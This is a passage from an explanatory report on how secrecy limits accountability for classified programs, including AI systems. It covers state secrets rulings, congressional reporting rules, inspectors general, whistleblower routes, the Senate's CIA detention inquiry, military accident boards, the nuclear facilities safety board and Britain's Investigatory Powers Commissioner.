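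The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) made the state secrets privilege harder to overcome. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in 2002 and 2003. A European court and a former Polish president had already said that the CIA had a prison in Poland. The Supreme Court held that the location could still be a state secret, because confirmation by the contractors would amount to confirmation by the CIA, which would break a promise to a foreign intelligence service.

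Justice Elena Kagan agreed about the location but would have let the contractors describe what happened in the cell, using a code name for the prison as they had in earlier testimony. Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would also have let the case continue, and accused the majority of protecting the government from embarrassment.

A day later, the Court decided *FBI v. Fazaga*, brought by Muslims in California who said the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. A surveillance law lets judges privately review whether electronic surveillance was legal, and a lower court had ruled that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), partly because the law never mentions the privilege, according to Justia's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022).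 This suggests that Congress would have to be explicit to replace the privilege. Bills introduced in 2009 would have made judges look at the evidence itself and required the attorney general to tell Congress of each claim within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* (2009). Congress didn't pass them.

### A hospital and a family

An English hospital that WannaCry shut down could not sue the NSA in an American court, because the harm happened abroad. An American hospital would not face that bar, but the discretionary function exception protects policy judgments such as keeping a flaw secret. Its best argument would therefore be that someone at the NSA broke a specific rule for guarding the stolen tool, EternalBlue. To prove this, the hospital would need the agency's own inquiry into the theft and evidence that the tool was the NSA's. After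 *Zubaydah*, it could not easily get that evidence from press reports or former contractors. It would also have to persuade the judge that the NSA should pay for what North Korea did with the tool.

If a family bereaved at Minab sued the United States, either the foreign-country exception or the combat exception would be enough to end the claim, so the government wouldn't need the privilege. The family could instead try suing a software company, relying on *Hencely* to argue that its product fell short of what the military had ordered. The privilege would matter most in that suit, because the contract, the test results and the record of what the software displayed are probably all classified.

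Iranian state media report other attempts. Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) reported on November 22 that the Iranian government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and the four European countries. Eight days later, Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) described the first hearing of a civil case in Tehran, where parents and survivors testified. The European suits face another kind of immunity, because the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that countries can't be sued in each other's courts over what their armed forces do in a war. A court in Tehran may rule for the families anyway, but it has no obvious way to make the United States pay or produce its files.

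### Who ends up paying

When nobody can sue the people responsible, the victims and their insurers mostly bear the loss. British taxpayers paid what WannaCry cost the NHS. The drug company Merck estimated that NotPetya had cost it $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government and the attack had come from Russia.

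A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023. The judges held that the exclusion applied to military action, and that no one would have understood it to include an attack on a drug company through accounting software. About $700 million was still in dispute when the remaining insurers settled in January 2024 on undisclosed terms.

Future victims of cyberattacks may recover less from their insurers. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from the most serious state-backed attacks. When a government blames a foreign state for an attack, as the United States and Britain did after NotPetya, it may give insurers a reason not to pay the victims.

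Civilians harmed by American strikes can sometimes get a condolence payment, which the military makes voluntarily and without admitting fault. Congress's auditors found in 2007 that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan could normally pay up to $2,500 for a death. A law passed in 2019 authorized up to $3 million a year for such payments, but the Pentagon made none in 2020, when it acknowledged killing 23 civilians. The law also requires a commander to find that the recipient is "friendly to the United States", a condition that a family in Iran may struggle to meet.

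Payments have been larger when governments got involved. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians on Flight 655, about $250,000 for each victim. It admitted no liability, and the money came nearly eight years after the shootdown. In 2016 it agreed to pay about €1.2 million to the family of Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker killed in Pakistan by a secret American drone strike. President Obama had declassified the operation's existence and apologized, but its details stayed secret. Compensation is therefore possible despite secrecy, but somebody has to acknowledge the death, and it evidently helps if the victim is from an allied country.

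### Legal exposure and candor

The government had already argued in *Reynolds* that liability makes people less honest about accidents. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing witness statements would discourage "uninhibited admissions" in later inquiries. This is plausible, although he offered no evidence and had an interest in winning the lawsuit. The B-29 report was frank about the crew's mistakes, even though the Tort Claims Act had made the government liable for them two years before the crash. The investigators presumably expected nobody outside to read the report, so confidentiality may have mattered more to them than immunity.

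The best evidence that liability leads people to write less down comes from private companies. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations or write no report at all, because they worried that courts would order the reports released. This left the companies with less to learn from. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of intelligence agencies or their contractors.

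The evidence on late reporting is mostly individual cases. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while federal regulators were investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year, and a jury later convicted its security chief of obstructing the regulators. He had as much reason to fear a regulator as a lawsuit, and a classified program usually has no such regulator.

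Liability law probably encourages military contractors to disclose dangers before an accident and discourages them from doing so afterwards. The *Boyle* defense requires a company to have warned the government about dangers it knew of, a condition the Court said it included so that manufacturers wouldn't keep quiet to protect a contract. A careful company will therefore want its warnings in writing. After an accident, however, what a company tells investigators may help someone sue it. Hencely built his case largely on the Army's own investigation of the bombing, as the law firm Bracewell (2026) points out, and that investigation drew on interviews with Fluor's staff. Other contractors' lawyers may now advise staff to say less to investigators.

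Immunity changes how people behave. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in military hospitals who could sue for malpractice with active-duty patients who, under *Feres*, could not. Doctors treated the patients who couldn't sue about 5% less intensively, with no measurable harm to their health. But the study measured only treatment, and doctors who order fewer defensive tests aren't necessarily more willing to admit mistakes.

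The Army's report on Bagram somewhat supports the idea that immunity makes candor easier. Hencely couldn't sue the Army, and Army investigators wrote bluntly about what had gone wrong. But they were bluntest about Fluor, even though the military had cleared a man it knew had a Taliban past.

The other cases point the opposite way. The government faced almost no risk from victims' lawsuits over EternalBlue, Stuxnet, the Kabul strike or Minab, yet it has been slow or silent in all of them. The officials who kept defending the Kabul strike may have feared for their careers, the president's standing or the country's reputation, but broader immunity from lawsuits would not have eased any of those fears.

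## Inspectors general, Congress and whistleblowers

People harmed by a classified program can seldom use the courts to find out what went wrong. Cleared overseers have a better chance, because they work outside the program's chain of command but can see its classified records. In the United States, the main ones are congressional committees and inspectors general, who audit and investigate agencies from within. They can't investigate a failure they haven't heard about, so their oversight depends heavily on who has to tell them and how quickly.

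### What agencies must tell Congress

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but don't require the committees' approval to start one. More specific duties apply to particular events.

| Event | Who receives notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New covert action | Both intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Normally before it starts |
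| Significant failure in intelligence work or a covert action | Both intelligence committees | None fixed |
| Illegal intelligence activity | Both intelligence committees | "Promptly" |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Armed services and appropriations committees of both houses | 48 hours afterwards |
| Serious problem found by the CIA's inspector general | CIA director, then both intelligence committees | Immediately, then seven days |
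| Whistleblower's credible "urgent concern" | Agency head, then both intelligence committees | 14 days, then seven |

The duty to report failures is loosely worded, though it looks like the most useful one after an accident. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, agencies must describe a significant intelligence failure in writing and explain why it matters, but only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. The section doesn't define "significant", so if a model misread satellite images for a year, the agency that relied on it would largely decide whether Congress needed to know.

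The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that a covert action is necessary. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice to the "Gang of Eight," made up of each party's leader in the House and Senate and its senior member on each intelligence committee. Congress created this option in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. The president must give written reasons for the limit and, every 180 days, either renew them or let the full committees see the finding. Meanwhile, the other committee members learn that a restricted notice exists and get a general description.

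The same law requires a written plan for responding if a covert action leaks to the public, but not for responding if the action spreads beyond its target and harms bystanders. If Stuxnet was an American covert action, as reporters believe, a plan for its spread would have been more useful than a plan for a leak to the American factory that had to remove it from its computers.

Congress added the 48-hour rule for cyber operations in 2017. According to the U.S. Code, the rule requires a report when, for example, the military expects a medium or high risk of collateral effects, retaliation or unwanted detection, or when such collateral effects occur. It exempts covert actions, which are reported to the intelligence committees instead, and attacks on a country that the United States is openly fighting. The military must still report within 48 hours if it uses an approved cyber weapon. In *The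 Bloody Nose*, Ali (2019) argued that the rule wouldn't change the oversight of some operations that prepare for a conventional attack. The defense committees also get a quarterly briefing on military cyber operations, which may fill part of this gap.

The two-day deadline may pass before anyone knows that something has gone wrong. If the damage appears three weeks later, the law doesn't clearly set a new 48-hour deadline.

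Once the committees know of a failure, they can question officials in private, subpoena records and cut a program's funding. Publishing what they learn is harder. Since 1976, the Senate committee has been able to vote to release classified information, but if the president objects, the full Senate decides. The Senate has apparently never overruled a president this way.

### AI failures

None of these duties mentions AI. The latest intelligence authorization act, part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), has four sections on AI. They require agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its safety and lawfulness, and to develop standards for testing it, but they don't require agencies to tell Congress when the AI fails.

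The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for the following year, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), comes closer because it would have intelligence agencies "systematically track and evaluate incidents" involving AI. But it defines incidents as compromises to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the standard terms for a security breach or outage. Like the White House's definition of AI incident response, this could leave out a wrong label from a model that was working normally. The provision also doesn't require the agencies to send Congress the results.

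The bill would require classified reports every six months on planned new uses of AI, including those that executive policy defines as "high-impact." President Trump revoked the high-impact category for national security systems 16 days after the committee approved the bill, so the requirement to report high-impact uses may now have little effect.

Two other provisions could help investigators more. One would order a review of how intelligence agencies use AI in lethal targeting, including how advanced models might cause errors. The other would require these agencies to label AI output that could inform such targeting. The label would list the model used, its task and a person to contact. If the Minab target file had carried such a label, investigators might have known on the first day whether a model had assessed the school.

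### Inspectors general

An inspector general is often the first cleared overseer to learn of a failure. Inspectors general have staff with clearances, can demand an agency's records and can report to Congress. When the CIA's inspector general finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the U.S. Code's *Inspector General for Agency* requires the director to send the report to the intelligence committees within seven days. Inspectors general can recommend changes, but they can't order an agency to fix a system, punish anyone or declassify the findings.

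The head of an agency can sometimes stop an inspector general's investigation. The Director of National Intelligence may block one by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect "vital national security interests", but must report this to congressional committees within seven days, according to the U.S. Code (2021). The defense secretary has a similar power over inquiries that involve operational plans or intelligence. Having to tell Congress probably discourages both officials from using these powers.

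Dismissing the inspector general is another way to stop an inquiry. On January 24, 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Department of Defense. He didn't give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September, a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could give proper notice and fire them again.

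The Pentagon inspector general's office kept working, and in December 2025 it published a report finding that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of planned strikes over the messaging app Signal, which could have endangered troops. This is good evidence that the office could still criticize the head of its own department. But the public already knew about the messages, because an official had accidentally added a journalist to the chat. An inspector general who finds a failure the public doesn't know about has less public support to rely on.

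By the summer of 2026, the intelligence community's inspector general, Christopher Fox, was asking for more power. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would give his office the law enforcement powers other major inspectors general have. Fox called an inspector general with these powers "the missing institutional safeguard in earlier eras of intelligence abuse", and argued that one could have preserved evidence and found misconduct sooner. He may be right about evidence, which matters a great deal when an agency can overwrite a model, but the powers wouldn't protect the inspector general from dismissal.

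### Auditors, the privacy board and the test office

GAO belongs to Congress, so a president can't simply fire its head. GAO's October 2026 audit of the Pentagon's AI work shows how much it can publish about a department with many secrets. GAO has less access to the intelligence agencies. In 2001, it told Congress that it hadn't actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s. A 2011 directive requires intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO's auditors, but generally keeps the auditors away from the agencies' core work of collection, analysis, counterintelligence and funding.

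The intelligence committees can direct GAO to conduct some audits of intelligence agencies. In August 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* directed GAO to audit the agencies' help in vetting Chinese applicants for student and research visas. The committee could presumably request an audit of a classified AI system too. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but Congress kept it roughly level. The 15-year term of GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, ended that December, and an acting head took over.

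The five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine classified counterterrorism programs. In 2014 it published a detailed report concluding that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was illegal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats, leaving one member, two short of a quorum. A judge found two of the dismissals unlawful in May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold in July. Without a quorum, the board can't issue that kind of report. Even with all five members, it could examine a watch list program like SKYNET but probably not a military targeting system used in a conventional war.

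The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation tries to catch failures before they hurt anyone. Congress created the office in 1983 because it didn't trust the military services to judge their own weapons. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the director must tell Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. The office also publishes an annual report, but since the 2021 edition it has moved some findings into a version the public can't read.

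In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46. He said that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible, but the military services that do the remaining tests also want their weapons approved. The office's authority also centers on large weapons programs, so the Pentagon might field a commercial language model without the office testing it.

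### A whistleblower's route to Congress

Suppose an NSA analyst discovers that a model keeps flagging innocent people as terrorists, and the analyst's manager won't act. The lawful route is to report an "urgent concern". The statute in PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* defines this to include a serious problem or violation of law in an intelligence activity, and lying to Congress about such an activity. Policy disagreements don't count, so the analyst could report the false matches, but not merely an objection to the agency using AI for this work.

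The analyst takes the complaint to an inspector general. Once the analyst confirms that they intend to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who must forward it to the intelligence committees within seven days and may add comments. No court can review these decisions, but the analyst may tell the committees that a complaint exists and when it was submitted.

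The whistleblower process used to be vulnerable to disputes over who decided what was urgent. In 2019 an intelligence employee complained about a phone call in which Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence consulted the Justice Department, and its opinion *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that he didn't have to forward the complaint to Congress, because a president's phone call wasn't an intelligence activity. Congress got the complaint only because the inspector general had told the committees that it existed, and the resulting pressure led the White House to release it. Trump fired the inspector general in April 2020.

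In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether a concern is urgent. The concern must still relate to an intelligence activity, and it is debatable whether a model that chooses targets from satellite images counts as one.

An analyst whose complaint the inspector general rejects can take it directly to the committees, but must first notify the agency's head and get instructions from them on how to do so securely. An agency head who is the subject of the complaint can therefore control the next step. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had been waiting for about eight months. The inspector general's office had found the specific allegations against her not credible, but the whistleblower still wanted Congress to see them and needed her instructions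 to proceed. Gabbard denied wrongdoing and said that nobody had told her until December that she had to provide instructions.

The Senate committee's 2027 bill would let whistleblowers who use the intelligence community or CIA procedures go ahead if the director gives no instructions within seven days. Senator Ron Wyden welcomed this but objected that whistleblowers would still have to show their complaints to the directors, who might retaliate. The committee voted nine to eight, along party lines, to reject his amendment for broader whistleblower protections. According to Wyden, earlier versions of the committee's bill had included some of those protections for five years.

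Retaliation against whistleblowers is illegal, but the remedy is weak. Most federal employees can take a reprisal case to an independent board and then to court. An intelligence employee goes to an inspector general and can then request review by a panel of inspectors general, which can only recommend a remedy to the agency's head. Losing a clearance can end a career in intelligence, and courts generally won't review the decision to revoke one. Nothing protects an analyst who gives classified evidence to a reporter, and the government pursued even a senior general in the Stuxnet leak inquiry.

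### Contractors and AI company staff

An engineer at an AI company might notice a failure before anyone in government does. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* confirms that employees of intelligence contractors can report an urgent concern in the same way as the analyst. Since December 2024, even a person without the necessary clearance has been able to disclose classified information to an intelligence inspector general if they follow the security procedures. This could help an engineer who isn't supposed to know how an agency uses the model but has worked it out from a support request.

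Protection from reprisal depends partly on which agency bought the model, so two engineers at one company who report the same defect could have quite different rights. Under one law, an employee whose company supplies an ordinary military command can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to the Pentagon's inspector general, certain officials or a member of Congress. If the company fires them for it and the Pentagon provides no remedy, they can sue. That law doesn't cover contractors' disclosures about intelligence agencies. Congress gave workers who make those disclosures separate protection in 2018, but left enforcement to the executive branch.

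Recent AI whistleblower legislation offers limited help with classified government programs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects safety employees at leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks. But its definition of such a risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" and requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect reports of AI dangers to public safety or national security. Neither measure would let an employee publish classified information.

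### The Senate's inquiry into CIA detention

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's secret prisons is the best test of what determined overseers with security clearances can do. After September 11, 2001, the CIA held and interrogated suspected terrorists abroad. Until September 2006, it briefed only the committee's leaders on the program. The other members officially learned of it the day President Bush announced it publicly.

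In December 2007 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate Intelligence Committee looked into what the tapes had shown, and in March 2009 it voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages. They found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, that at least 26 of them didn't meet the agency's own standard for detention, and that the agency had repeatedly given the White House, Congress and the public inaccurate information.

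The CIA cooperated enough to make this possible, but it had many ways to slow the work. It insisted that the staff read the records on its premises, and it paid contractors to review every document before handing it over. In 2010 it removed about 900 documents that the staff had already been able to read. The White House withheld some 9,400 others while it considered whether to claim executive privilege. The Justice Department was conducting a criminal inquiry at the same time, so the staff couldn't interview the officials involved, and most Republicans on the committee withdrew from the study for that reason.

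In January 2014, CIA employees searched computer files the agency had set aside for the Senate Intelligence Committee, looking for evidence of how the committee's staff had obtained an internal CIA review. The agency also asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the staff. The CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and the director, John Brennan, apologized. A board he appointed then recommended no punishment.

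The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after eight months of argument over what to black out. The full report is still secret. The CIA admitted serious management failures but disputed the conclusion that its harsh interrogations had produced no unique intelligence. Republican members objected that the staff had written the report without conducting interviews. That's a fair criticism, although the staff had transcripts of interviews from earlier internal inquiries.

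Congress acted on the findings in 2015 by limiting all government interrogators to methods in the Army's field manual. The inquiry led to a public account and a new law, but it took more than five years and relied on a written record that the CIA had largely kept. With the tapes destroyed, it would probably have been much harder without the cables and emails.

### Whether these channels are enough

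President Obama defended the existing channels in August 2013, after NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked files on the agency's surveillance. Obama said Snowden could have used "other avenues" and cited an order he had signed to protect intelligence whistleblowers, though the order didn't protect contractors like Snowden from reprisal. His defense of the channels still has considerable merit, because a cleared overseer can read the whole file without showing it to an enemy and can check whether an alarming document means what it seems to. The detention study and the Signal report also show that overseers can reach embarrassing conclusions and publish them.

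Critics reply that the overseers are outmatched. The Senate committee has a few dozen staff to oversee agencies for which the president requested $81.9 billion in fiscal year 2027, and they cover everything from satellites to Ukraine. In its August report, the committee complained that barriers between the military's secret programs and those of the intelligence agencies "impede oversight". According to the House bill, a significant amount of intelligence spending doesn't appear in the budget documents sent to Congress. Only one intelligence agency has ever received a clean financial audit, according to Federal News Network.

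Even before AI, some lawmakers lacked the expertise to evaluate classified programs. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members briefed on the NSA's secret surveillance program, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". The secrecy rules kept him from consulting anyone who was, so he felt unable to evaluate the program. A senator told under the same rules that a targeting model had failed would probably find it even harder to know what to ask.

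More staff and engineers would help with this, but they wouldn't make a committee's majority want to investigate. Each party seems to notice missing information most when the other holds the White House. Wyden called the 2027 bill a "dramatic retreat" from oversight, partly because the majority had refused to consider his two amendments on classified activities that worried him. Republicans on the committee complained that the Biden administration hadn't told Congress about changes in intelligence sharing with Israel.

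The Minab strike is a partial exception because members of both parties wanted the findings, but they still hadn't received them by late November, despite the threat to Hegseth's travel funds.

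## Oversight bodies that already work inside secrecy

Lawmakers who want the Minab findings have to ask the Pentagon, which can delay its response. Other overseers are harder to delay because the law gives them a regular role in secret work. American air-crash investigators, a safety board for nuclear weapons sites, and the bodies that supervise British and Dutch intelligence agencies have worked this way for years. They all publish something, and their records show what this kind of oversight can achieve and how it tends to fail.

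### Two investigations of one crash

After a serious crash, the US military normally runs two separate inquiries. A confidential safety board looks for ways to prevent another crash, and an accident board writes a report for the families, the courts and the public. In the Air Force, the safety board follows instruction DAFI 91-204 and the accident board follows DAFI 51-307. Senior commanders appoint the members of both boards, who usually include a pilot, a maintenance specialist and a doctor.

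Safety investigators must tell everyone they interview that the Air Force does not use privileged safety information to punish or discipline people, according to The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025). A mechanic who left a bolt loose can therefore admit it. Investigators can make a similar promise to the companies that built the aircraft, which also have reasons to withhold information. The privilege covers these statements and the board's deliberations. The U.S. Air Force's *PSI Cover Sheet* (2023) justifies the privilege by citing a "national defense need for rapid and accurate assessment" of what causes accidents, and warns that anyone who leaks the material may lose their job or face prosecution.

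The military can still court-martial the mechanic despite the promise, but prosecutors have to build their case from other evidence. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), commanders may not even use a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation. A criminal inquiry takes priority until investigators have ruled out a crime.

The safety board gives the accident board its factual material, such as flight data and the examination of the wreckage, but keeps the confidential interviews. The accident board has to question the witnesses again without promising confidentiality. These witnesses may have to testify under oath and may bring a lawyer, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), a joint instruction on accident investigations.

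A 1992 law, the U.S. Code's *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*, governs the public half. It requires the accident report to give the investigators' opinion of the cause if the evidence supports one, and otherwise to describe what substantially contributed to the accident. On request, the service must release unclassified tapes and scientific reports early if it would release them with the final report anyway and if doing so would not hamper the investigators or compromise national security. Nobody may use the investigators' opinion of the cause as evidence in court, so the board can give the families the facts and blame the Air Force without giving the families' lawyers an admission of liability.

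Courts have protected confidential witness statements to military safety investigators since *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963). A man injured in the crash of an Air Force bomber wanted the safety report for his lawsuit against a manufacturer. A federal appeals court let the government withhold what witnesses had said in confidence, because releasing it would make future investigations less effective, but ordered the release of what Air Force mechanics had found in the wreckage. This compromise was much better than the Supreme Court's decision ten years earlier in *Reynolds*, which let the Air Force withhold a whole accident report.

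*United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984) arose after Captain Richard Hoover was seriously injured when he ejected from an F-106 fighter and sued the makers of the ejection equipment. The companies tried to get around the privilege with a Freedom of Information request, but the Air Force withheld the confidential statements of Hoover and the airman who had maintained his parachute. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the withholding, reasoning that the companies should not get through a records request what they could not get in a lawsuit.

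Outsiders can't compare the two sets of interviews, so it is hard to measure whether the promise makes witnesses more honest. The public reports can be blunt. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan, killing all eight people on board. About eight months later, the accident board blamed a gearbox failure and the pilot's decision to keep flying despite repeated warnings. It also criticized how the aircraft's program office had managed the risk of such failures. The public still lacks a similar account for Minab.

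Other reports have been less convincing. Captain Jeffrey Haney died in an F-22 in Alaska in 2010 after a malfunction cut off his oxygen, and the accident board blamed him. In 2013 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the board's evidence did not support its conclusion, but the Air Force stood by that conclusion. An accident board reports to a commander in the service that chose the aircraft, and a pilot who died in the crash cannot dispute its findings.

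The public half of a split investigation also depends on how secret the aircraft is. Lieutenant Colonel Eric Schultz died in a crash in Nevada in September 2017, and the Air Force refused to say what he had been flying. It apparently never published an accident report. A safety board may well have found the cause and fixed the problem anyway, since its work doesn't have to be public. After a split investigation of a secret AI system, the agency could likewise learn from the failure without the public learning anything about it.

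### A safety board for nuclear weapons sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is more independent, because its members don't belong to the organization they oversee. The Department of Energy runs the sites that build and maintain American nuclear weapons, and also regulates their safety. Congress authorized the board in September 1988 amid growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public (Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The president appoints its five civilian members with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the DNFSB.

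The board's members and technical staff have security clearances, and the board keeps inspectors at the main weapons sites. It can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and require the department to report on a problem. The federal regulation *10 CFR Part 1708* also lets the board promise confidentiality in its own safety investigations, much as the Air Force does in its investigations.

The board can't close a plant or order the department to act. Its main tool is a formal recommendation to the energy secretary, which it publishes without any classified details. The secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it, and must explain a rejection publicly. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health, it also sends the recommendation to the president.

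In 2009 the board recommended urgent work on PF-4, the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. It warned that a fire after an earthquake could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the radiation dose in the department's guideline. Although PF-4 is one of the most sensitive buildings in the country, the board described this danger without revealing anything about weapon design. The department accepted the recommendation and strengthened the building, but publicity didn't settle the matter. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) says the board issued another report on PF-4 in October 2025. When the energy secretary rejected a 2019 recommendation about tritium facilities in South Carolina, the board could only repeat it.

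The worst dispute was about access. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which told its staff and contractors how to deal with the board. The order let them withhold drafts and records of internal deliberations, and it put some lower-hazard facilities outside the board's oversight. The department said it was clarifying everyone's roles, but the board's governing law contained no such exceptions. An overseer that sees only final documents can't find out which warnings the managers rejected, though an agency does need some privacy to discuss half-formed ideas.

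The board could not force the department to back down, but it objected in public letters and hearings, and in December 2019 Congress took its side and amended the law. The law now guarantees the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary, regardless of a facility's hazard rating. The department may refuse only people who lack a clearance or a need to know. The department revised its order in 2020, and in 2022 the two sides signed an agreement on working together.

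The same 2019 act also weakened the board by barring most members from serving after their terms expire, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). By January 2025 the board had two members, one short of a quorum. Acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Before leaving, Summers gave senior staff limited powers, such as demanding reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*.

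The Spokesman-Review reported that month that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations in January 2026 unless the administration filled the empty seats. Without that power, the staff could still inspect the sites and write to the department, but the secretary would not have to answer. A president can disable a board like this by leaving its seats empty, without firing anyone or changing the law.

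### British judges and error reports

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, is a retired senior judge who supervises how about 600 public authorities use surveillance, hacking, informants and other covert powers. These authorities include the police and the three main intelligence agencies: MI5, which works mostly inside Britain; the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), which works abroad; and GCHQ. He also oversees GCHQ's process for handling software flaws. His office, IPCO, employs inspectors and takes advice from a panel of technical experts. The other judges who decide on warrants are called Judicial Commissioners.

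Before MI5 can intercept a suspect's calls, a minister has to approve a warrant and a Judicial Commissioner has to approve the minister's decision. The judge reviews whether the minister had adequate grounds to find the warrant necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, MI5 can start intercepting before the judge reviews the warrant, but the review has to take place within three working days.

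The latest figures are in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Authorities issued 363,656 warrants and authorizations that year. About 95% were for communications data, which shows who contacted whom and when but not what they said, and judges see few of those. Judges refused 13 of the roughly 7,200 applications they could refuse, or about 0.2%. They asked for more information in 93 cases, and most applicants then satisfied them. We can't tell from the low refusal rate alone whether agencies prepare careful applications because they know a judge will read them or whether the judges are too deferential.

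After the approval stage, IPCO relies on inspections and on authorities reporting their own errors. In 2024 it carried out 393 inspections, and the intelligence agencies reported 333 errors (203 by MI5, 116 by GCHQ and 14 by SIS), up from 222 the year before. IPCO attributes much of the increase to better checking. MI5, for example, had begun auditing the reasons its staff gave for searching large collections of personal data, and found many typing mistakes. Other problems were more worrying. MI5 found ten more cases in which hidden cameras had kept taking pictures after their authorization ended or staff had been slow to cancel an authorization. MI5 and GCHQ also couldn't find a considerable number of memory sticks, laptops and similar devices. Some might have held Top Secret material, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN.

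Under section 231 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the commissioner must also inform a person of an error if it caused them significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. A breach of their human rights is not enough by itself. To judge the public interest, the commissioner weighs the seriousness of the error against the risk of harming national security, the fight against serious crime, the economy or the work of the intelligence agencies. The commissioner must also tell anyone informed of an error about their right to take the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that can hear secret evidence and award compensation.

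Of the four arrangements, only this one gives an overseer a duty to tell individual victims, but few are ever told. *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers* (McNamara, 2019) counted 24 serious errors and eight notifications in an early report. For 2018, IPCO reported eight findings of serious error and told the people affected that they could go to the tribunal. In 2020 it investigated 29 potentially serious errors and found significant harm in four, according to *Report published on use of covert powers* (Jacques, 2022). In 2024 it found no serious errors, so it notified nobody. In the nine cases it investigated most closely, police trying to help someone in danger went to the wrong address, and Leveson decided that the residents had not suffered significant harm.

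The notification duty is also limited to errors by public authorities. In early 2024, a fault in one telecommunications company's systems caused errors in records it gave to every police force in the country. IPCO investigated enough to satisfy itself that nobody had been harmed, but because the fault was the company's, the commissioner had no power to classify it as a serious error. The duty might also exclude errors caused by a private vendor's faulty AI model, unless the agency broke a rule by using the model.

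In 2024 IPCO defined which AI tools it would oversee, including those that help agencies apply for warrants, analyze the data they collect or decide what to delete. The definition also covers AI features inside ordinary office software. Inspectors now use the definition on their visits, but the published error figures have no separate category for AI.

### When the overseer gets a false answer

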